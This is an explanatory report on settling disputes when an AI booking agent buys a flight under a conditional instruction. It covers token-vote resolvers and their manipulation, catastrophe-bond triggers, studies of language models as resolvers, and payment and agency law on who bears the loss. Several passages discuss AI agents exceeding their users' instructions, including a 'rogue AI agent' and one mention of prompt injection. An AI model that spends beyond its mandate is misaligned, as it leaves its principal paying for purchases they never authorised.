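Proposers need to be much surer than challengers. Polymarket Guide puts the reward for a correct, unchallenged proposal at $5. If someone always successfully challenges wrong answers, and a wrong answer loses the proposer $750, proposing is profitable only when the proposer is more than 750/755, or 99.3%, certain. People can rarely be that certain about an ambiguous event.

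### When a vote is worth buying

A token vote is unsafe if the voters can gain more from a false answer than it costs them to impose it. Liu and colleagues express this as a condition on three quantities. Let W be the value of the tokens taking part in the vote, α the share needed to win, and π the most that an attacker could gain. Manipulation can't pay if

αW ≥ π,

provided that the attackers lose the tokens they used. UMA's threshold is 65%. If tokens worth $10 million take part, attackers need $6.5 million worth, and a question on which they could make $4 million is safe. Two such questions at the same time aren't, because the same tokens can decide both and the possible gain is $8 million.

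Liu and colleagues compared this condition with data on 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They estimated the gain from the total value of open positions, which probably overstates it, since an attacker would first have to acquire nearly all the losing positions. But they also overstate the cost of attacking UMA as it works today, because UMA treats the winning answer as correct by definition, so a successful attacker forfeits no tokens. The attacker loses money only if the token's price falls, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that a lower price would make the next attack cheaper.

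An attacker may not need to buy anything, since *SoK* reports that the thirteen largest wallets held over 65% of the votes, enough to meet the threshold. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer in nearly one in five disputes over the previous year. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and attributed the complaints to traders who had lost their bets.

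The strongest example against UMA is a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No such agreement existed, but voters chose "yes". According to Crypto Valley Journal, a single actor cast 25% of the votes.

An attacker wouldn't target a vote over one $640 ticket, but might if a storm delayed hundreds of flights overnight and a single vote determined whether those delays counted as cancellations. With 20,000 affected permissions of up to $900 each, that vote would control as much as $18 million.

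Liu and colleagues propose a second review, in which trusted reviewers examine a vote if somebody appeals. Voters who supported a false answer would lose their tokens, and the money would compensate the people they had harmed, but the original payout would stand. They estimate that rewards of at most about $120 would attract enough honest voters for 99% of the markets their design accepts, if checking an answer costs a voter $1 on average. But they assume that each question has one correct answer. They exclude the suit and the Strategy sale for this reason, and would have to exclude the fourteen-hour delay too. Reviewers can't fairly punish a voter for choosing one of two reasonable meanings.

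### An exact trigger that missed a hurricane

The parties can also choose a trigger that leaves nothing to interpret. In 2024 Jamaica had $150 million of cover from a catastrophe bond arranged by the World Bank. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money to the insured country if a disaster meets a formula. According to Artemis, a news service on this market, the formula uses a grid of 19 areas on and around the island. A hurricane triggers a payment only if it passes through one of them with a low enough central pressure, a measure of its strength.

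Hurricane Beryl struck Jamaica in July 2024, and the prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area. Near the coast, the reported pressure rose from 959 to 965 millibars as the storm weakened. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) quotes an advisory to investors that the storm had not reached the air pressure required by Jamaica's bond, so the country received nothing from it. The formula had worked as written, which left little to dispute except the decision to use it.

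Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) criticised the bond's design, but also noted that a trigger that pays more often makes a bond more expensive. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection defended the wider arrangement. He thought Jamaica's other disaster funding had provided enough money after Beryl, according to Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*.

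Hurricane Melissa met the trigger conditions in October 2025. World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November, ten days after the storm reached land, that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, had done the calculation. In May 2026 the World Bank issued a larger bond for Jamaica, with $200 million of cover over four hurricane seasons (*Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, World Bank, 2026). The Melissa payout showed that the bond pays promptly after an extreme storm. It doesn't resolve the complaint about Beryl, which caused serious damage but fell just short of the threshold, although Jamaica's decision to renew suggests that its government accepts that limitation.

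The traveller could replace "cancels" with "cancels or delays by more than twelve hours". The fourteen-hour delay would then clearly count, but an eleven-hour delay would not, even if it also made the traveller miss the meeting. With several thresholds, a delay just short of twelve hours would still get the traveller some help. For example, the agent might be allowed to spend up to $400 after a delay of six hours and up to $900 after twelve.

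An exact trigger also needs a reliable source. Protos describes a Polymarket question on whether a US government department would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules used the figure on a particular website, which displayed more than $3 billion. The answer was still contentious, because the website took its data from the department's own false claims.

### Language models as resolvers

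A language model can read the rule, the airline's notice and the news within seconds. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tests how often models then get the answer right, using 1,189 questions that staff at the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. Three models received the same search results for each question, and each answered yes or no and gave a confidence level.

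| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 59.0% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.1% |

The second opinions added very little. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. In practice the models often failed on the same questions, and the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69. Debate made the answers worse, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others that had been right. This is a bad sign for disputes in which both sides submit arguments to a model, since the more persuasive side may be wrong.

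Kota found the models more promising for sorting questions. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A platform could let models settle those questions and send the rest to people. Results varied by subject, from 92.9% for sports to 58.0% for questions about companies. Flight status is probably closer to sports, where an official result is easy to find. The study used small or older models, so current ones may do better. Its text and tables are inconsistent about whether one of the models was GPT-5 Nano or GPT-4o.

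Most of Kota's questions were probably never in dispute, whereas *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) covers only disputed ones. It tested five models with web search on 259 Polymarket questions that had been challenged at least once. The models gave the same answer as UMA in 71% to 90% of cases, with DeepSeek V3.1 highest. These figures measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so matching a manipulated vote would raise a model's score. The study also relied on a prompt to keep the models from using later information. Even a model that followed the prompt could have looked up the market price, which often reveals the expected ruling. In the Strategy case, for example, the price of "yes" had fallen below one cent before the vote ended.

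Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a dispute from the wording of a question. The best model was right 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A traveller who asked a model on Wednesday whether the instruction was clear enough would therefore get little reliable help, unless the model did better on a sentence about flights than on market rules.

GenLayer, a blockchain project, builds language models into its resolver. One computer running a model proposes an answer, and a small group of others, which may run different models, votes on whether to accept it. A party who disagrees can pay to appeal to a larger group. Appeals make bribery harder, but Kota's results suggest that the extra models will repeat many of the same mistakes.

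Models are by far the cheapest resolvers. Kota cites a cost of about half a cent per question for a bot that UMA has tried. Models also have no bets of their own, though whoever chooses the model and writes its prompt may have a stake in the answer.

### Holding the money or asking first

An escrow holds the money until somebody decides who gets it. ERC-8183, a 2026 draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, uses escrow for work that agents do for each other. A client locks up the payment for a job, a provider submits the result, and an evaluator whom they named at the start marks the job as complete or rejects it. If the job expires first, the client gets the money back. The evaluator can be a person, a program or a language model.

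Escrow makes a wrong decision easier to avoid, because no money moves until the evaluator has decided. It suits a delivery better than a flight, because the ticket seller would have to keep a $640 seat off the market while the evaluator considered the delay, and would want a fee for that. The evaluator's independence depends on who appoints it. If the booking platform appoints its own subsidiary as evaluator, the escrow protects the traveller very little.

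If the agent pauses to ask the principal, no outside resolver is needed. When the airline announces the fourteen-hour delay, the agent can put a free hold on the seat and message the traveller with the facts, the price and when the hold ends. The traveller is deciding about their own money, so their bias does no harm, and they know better than any panel whether the meeting still matters. After the purchase, the traveller can't settle the question alone, because they know which meaning of "cancelled" would bring a refund and the platform can't be expected to take their word.

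| Procedure | Speed | Cost | Can somebody reverse the result? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Minutes, or months if somebody sues | Almost nothing unless contested | A court can, often too late | The principal chose them |
| Documents alone | Seconds for software, up to five banking days at a bank | Low | Usually only through a separate claim | High, if the issuer of the document is honest |
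| Expert panel | Days | High, but many contracts can share it | Outside reviewers, if the panel is divided | Members may hold positions |
| Bond and token vote | Two hours, or four to six days if disputed | A $750 bond on each side | Not after the final vote | Voters may hold positions |
| Exact trigger | Seconds to days | Low | Only if the source made an error | High, if nobody controls the measurement |
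| Language models | Seconds | Around a cent | Easily, if a person hears appeals | No stake of their own, but shared errors |
| Escrow with an evaluator | As fast as the evaluator | A fee, and money tied up | Not after the money moves | Depends on who appoints the evaluator |
| Asking the principal | Minutes, or a whole night | Some of their attention | Nothing has happened yet | None needed before the purchase |

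Only the quick procedures can help before the agent buys, because seats on other flights may sell out within the hour. For the fourteen-hour delay, the agent should hold a seat and ask the traveller, then the named colleague if the traveller doesn't answer. If neither replies before the hold ends, the agent needs a default to follow, which the traveller should set on Wednesday. A traveller who would rather waste $640 than miss the meeting could tell the agent to treat any delay past midnight as a cancellation.

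A dispute after the purchase allows more time for a decision but not much more spending. The platform could first compare the airline's notice with the rule, then let models settle the case if they agree with high confidence. A person outside the company should hear the remaining cases. That person would probably have to decide whether a fourteen-hour delay is a cancellation, at least until somebody publishes a ruling that later travellers can adopt in their instructions.

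## Who bears the loss when the principal denies that the condition was met?

A resolver may decide that the airline never cancelled flight 417, but that decision doesn't return the $640 the agent spent. The traveller can try to recover it from the bank that issued the card, the company that provides the booking agent, or the seller of the ticket. Each claim falls under a different body of law, so a traveller with a good case against the provider may have none against the bank.

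### Actual and apparent authority

All three claims depend partly on whether the agent had authority to buy. The usual American guide is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of judge-made law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to it that the principal wants it to act that way. It has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that it has authority.

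Suppose the agent buys a seat while flight 417 is still on schedule, and shows the seller a signed mandate for a seat on any carrier for up to $900. The traveller didn't want this purchase, so the agent probably had no actual authority. But the seller had good reason to think it did, and can probably hold the traveller to the contract. AP2's built-in constraints can't express a cancellation condition, so an ordinary AP2 mandate would leave the traveller bound in the same way. A custom constraint would help if the seller could see it, because a seller who ignored it could hardly claim to have relied on the mandate.

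### Debit cards, credit cards and wire transfers

The main American law for debit cards is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, implemented by Regulation E. It caps a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers, usually at $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days and at $500 if they report it later. Under the regulation's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

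The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or another means of access. Under the commentary, if a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. A traveller who gave the booking agent a debit card would therefore probably bear the whole $640, even if the airline never cancelled. Withdrawing the permission in the booking app at 16:30 wouldn't be enough, because the notice has to reach the bank.

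It would not help the traveller to argue that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. If the relevant person is the company behind the agent, the traveller gave that company the card, and if the agent is only the traveller's tool, the traveller initiated the payment.

Fraud can change who bears the loss. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a payment as unauthorised if a criminal makes it with card details stolen from a company that the consumer trusted with them. They also rule out increasing the consumer's liability for carelessness. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the criminal supplies a false statement but the traveller's own agent makes the payment. The FAQs have no example of this.

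Some banks have tried to settle the matter by contract. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan Chase will apply a similar clause from January 2027, although it doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. The clauses can therefore restate the rule about exceeding authority, but they probably can't make a customer pay for transactions made by a thief who takes over the agent.

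Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. If the mandate gave the seller good reason to trust the agent, the agent may have had apparent authority, and the traveller could owe $640 instead of $50.

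Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that they, or somebody they designated, did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A cardholder would have a weak case on these grounds against a carrier that supplied exactly the seat the agent ordered. But a legal commentary on Mondaq predicts that consumers who dislike an agent's choice will dispute the charge anyway, and that the merchant will bear the loss in practice if they succeed.

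Businesses have less protection. If a company's agent pays by wire transfer, the payment is governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted. The bank and the company can agree on a security procedure, such as a signature with a registered key. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company must normally accept the payment, even if nobody authorised it. An exception covers orders from outsiders who got access through no source the company controlled, but not orders from the company's own agent.

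Section 4A-202 also requires the bank to follow the customer's written restrictions on which orders it may accept. A company could in principle forbid its bank to pay an airline without a signed cancellation notice, but most banks would presumably refuse an account on those terms.

### Consent in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, Article 72 requires the bank to show that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that somebody used the payer's card isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud by the payer. If the card was lost or stolen, the payer bears at most €50, except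 in cases of fraud or serious fault such as gross negligence. The rules in the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are nearly the same, with a £35 limit.

Neither text has an explicit equivalent of the American comment about a co-worker who exceeds their authority. A bank would argue that the traveller consented by giving the agent access. The traveller would reply that they consented only to payments after a cancellation. The outcome would probably depend on the form of consent agreed with the bank, which favours the bank if the cancellation condition appears only in the booking app.

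Article 97 also complicates advance permission. A customer who initiates an online payment must normally authenticate it in a way that is tied to a specific amount and payee, and on Wednesday the traveller knows neither. Different rules apply to payments that a seller initiates under an earlier mandate. Under Article 76, the payer can get such a payment refunded if the mandate named no exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A charge of $640 under a $900 limit would be very unlikely to qualify.

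British credit-card users can also claim against the card issuer under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 if the seller breached the contract or made a misrepresentation, for purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. Such a claim would help if the new carrier failed to fly, but not if it flew as promised and the agent should never have booked.

### The seller and the chargeback

In every US state except New York, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The traveller therefore can't get out of the contract simply because a program made the booking. A federal rule on free cancellation within 24 hours won't help either, because it covers only bookings made at least a week before departure.

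In practice, the traveller can contest the payment through a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses it through the card network. The issuer usually reimburses the customer first. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuer may then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and so to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised and authenticated the payment. The November 2025 commentary found no generally accepted way to prove this when an agent makes the purchase. A signed mandate is meant to provide that proof.

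Another law-firm analysis on Mondaq calls the difficult cases "misauthorized". The principal delegated something, the agent was genuine and the merchant relied on legitimate signals, yet the principal rejects the result. A purchase triggered by a disputed cancellation fits this description. The merchant's position is strong because it delivered what the agent ordered and could not have known about flight 417. Large merchants can also shift the risk to the agent's platform by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power to do so.

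### Can software reasonably understand an instruction?

The dispute with the agent's provider is the least settled. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words designate or imply, based on the agent's reasonable understanding of those words and the principal's objectives when it acts. A human assistant who books a seat after a fourteen-hour delay can rely on this rule, even if the traveller later says that only a formal cancellation counted.

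The rule could reasonably be extended to software. The test is largely objective, since a court asks how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have read the instruction. It can answer that from the instruction and the notices, without deciding whether a language model believes anything. The provider, as a company, can be an agent in law, so a court could treat the software's reading as the provider's own. Without some such rule, the provider would have to bear losses caused by ambiguities in users' own instructions.

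The Restatement's commentary supports the opposite conclusion. It says that a computer program cannot be an agent because it is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. Extending the rule to software is also arguably unfair, because a rule that protects a human who did their best with unclear orders would then protect a company whose staff never read the instruction. Software may also miss things that are obvious to people. The first Mondaq commentary gives the example of an agent that books a connection matching every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

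Courts have sometimes avoided the question by looking at the people behind the program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when writing the software, and ruled against the exchange. The court relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same outputs. That reasoning fits a fixed rule that checks the status feed, but it fits poorly with a language model because the developers cannot say in advance how the model will read "cancels".

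The extension seems defensible only where a competent human travel agent could have read the instruction the same way.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent use a website that forbids it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the assistant from Amazon's site, finding a likely breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As a commentary on Mondaq explains, the decision followed a 2016 case in which Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with it.

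The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the user's own browser communicates with Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that this was the user. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

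Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the trial judge had dismissed parts of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

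The appeal court said expressly that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service, and it left open whether Perplexity is liable in tort. It did not decide that a user's permission overrides a site's prohibition. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. A traveller whose agent buys from a carrier that bans agents could face a similar problem, at least if the carrier's terms let it cancel the ticket. National Law Review reports that Delta has already shut agents out, so an authorisation for "any carrier" may include carriers the agent cannot use.

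Describing the agent as a tool would also help a bank or seller, because it makes the purchase look like the traveller's own act. But the ruling interprets one statute on one set of facts, and the answer might be different if the agent contacted the airline directly from its provider's servers.

### Three versions of flight 417

In each version, the agent is genuine, the traveller gave it a card, and another carrier sells it a $640 seat as promised. Under American law, the bank and the seller would probably keep the money, so the traveller would have to seek to recover the loss from someone else.

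In one version, the airline's feed mistakenly marks flight 417 as cancelled, but the flight leaves on time. The traveller's rule names that feed as its source. The agent reasonably believes the traveller wants the purchase, and the provider does what it promised. The traveller would probably bear the loss unless the airline pays.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) offers some precedent for making an airline pay when its status feed is wrong. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable when a chatbot on its website misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A wrong status feed looks similar, but Moffatt had read the message himself, so a court would have to accept that an airline owes the same care to a customer whose software reads a feed. The feed's terms may also disclaim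 accuracy. If an independent status service made the mistake, the traveller may have no contract with it.

In another version, the feed correctly reports that the airline has cancelled Saturday's flight 417, but the agent thinks the report is about Friday's flight. No careful assistant would make that mistake, so the agent lacked actual authority. The traveller must still pay the bank and the seller, but has a good claim against the provider for the $640, so the provider should probably bear the loss unless its terms cap or exclude its liability.

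Those terms are the main uncertainty in the United States. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and doesn't let the trader exclude that duty. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wasted fare. A traveller who runs a free agent on their own laptop may have nobody to claim against.

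In the last version, the agent treats the fourteen-hour delay as a cancellation and the traveller does not. If the reasonable-understanding rule applies, the traveller probably bears the loss, because a competent human could have read the instruction either way. If it doesn't, the result depends on who chose the word "cancelled". Courts often read an unclear standard term against the party that drafted it, and EU and UK consumer law require the meaning most favourable to the consumer. These rules would help a traveller who ticked a box in the provider's app much more than one who typed the instruction.

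Which definition favours the provider also depends on whether the agent bought a ticket. A provider that publishes its definition before Friday therefore avoids having to defend a narrow one in some disputes and a broad one in others.

### The argument over who should pay

In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and said that dispute procedures leave out some of the parties involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a more specific problem raised on 19 November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York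 told the conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

For flight 417, the bank would see a normal-looking $640 payment to an airline. Regulation E requires the bank to investigate a reported error promptly, without waiting for the customer to send more information. The bank would have to decide whether the permission covered the payment without ever having seen it.

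Federal officials have not settled the question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build. At a Senate hearing in November, a nominee for a senior Treasury post declined to say who should be responsible for an unauthorised transfer by a "rogue AI agent", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

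At an Indian industry summit in October, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, Nirav Kamdar, proposed that the customer could bear the loss if their mandate left out suitable safeguards (reported in Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). The regulated company responsible for the agent could bear it if the agent departed from a clear mandate. This is sensible for the misread date, but for the long delay it puts the loss on the customer, who is least likely to know that "cancelled" has several meanings.

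Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She compares this with the introduction of chip cards, when card networks shifted certain counterfeit losses to whichever party had not adopted the technology. Under her test, the airline in the flight 417 case would pay for its false notice, and the provider would pay for the misread date. The provider would probably also pay for the ambiguous delay, since one company can define "cancelled" once for all its users. The test works less well when each party could have prevented the loss cheaply. For example, a traveller who ignored a clear question about long delays should bear at least part of the loss.

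### The records that would decide the case

Whichever rule a court adopts, it needs to know what the traveller approved and what the agent knew when it paid. Five records would answer most of its questions:

| Record | What it could establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording shown to the principal | Whether the traveller saw a definition of "cancelled", and who wrote it | The provider, unless the traveller kept a copy |
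| The rule version | Whether the software enforced the rule that the traveller approved or a later one | The provider |
| The attester's statement | Whether the notice was false or the agent misread it | The airline or status service, and the provider if it saved a copy |
| The times | Whether the cancellation, its report, any reinstatement, any withdrawal of permission and the payment came in the required order | Divided among all the parties |
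| The decision log | Which facts the decision point used, and why it permitted the purchase | The provider |

The attester's statement shows whether the notice was false or the agent misread the date. The original signed notice is much better evidence than the agent's summary, because a summary would repeat the misreading. In the case of the fourteen-hour delay, everybody agrees about the notice, so the wording matters most. The first Mondaq commentary warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. The record has to establish what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions.

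The times should include when the traveller told the bank, as well as the provider, that the agent was no longer authorised to pay. Under Regulation E, who bears the loss from a later transfer can depend on when the bank was told.

Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to check whether their contracts give them access to an agent's logs and the record of the user's instructions. Consumers need that access more, because the provider holds most of the evidence and is also the party they are most likely to sue. The booking app could send the traveller a signed copy of the wording and the rule on Wednesday, then a copy of the notice and the decision as soon as the agent pays.
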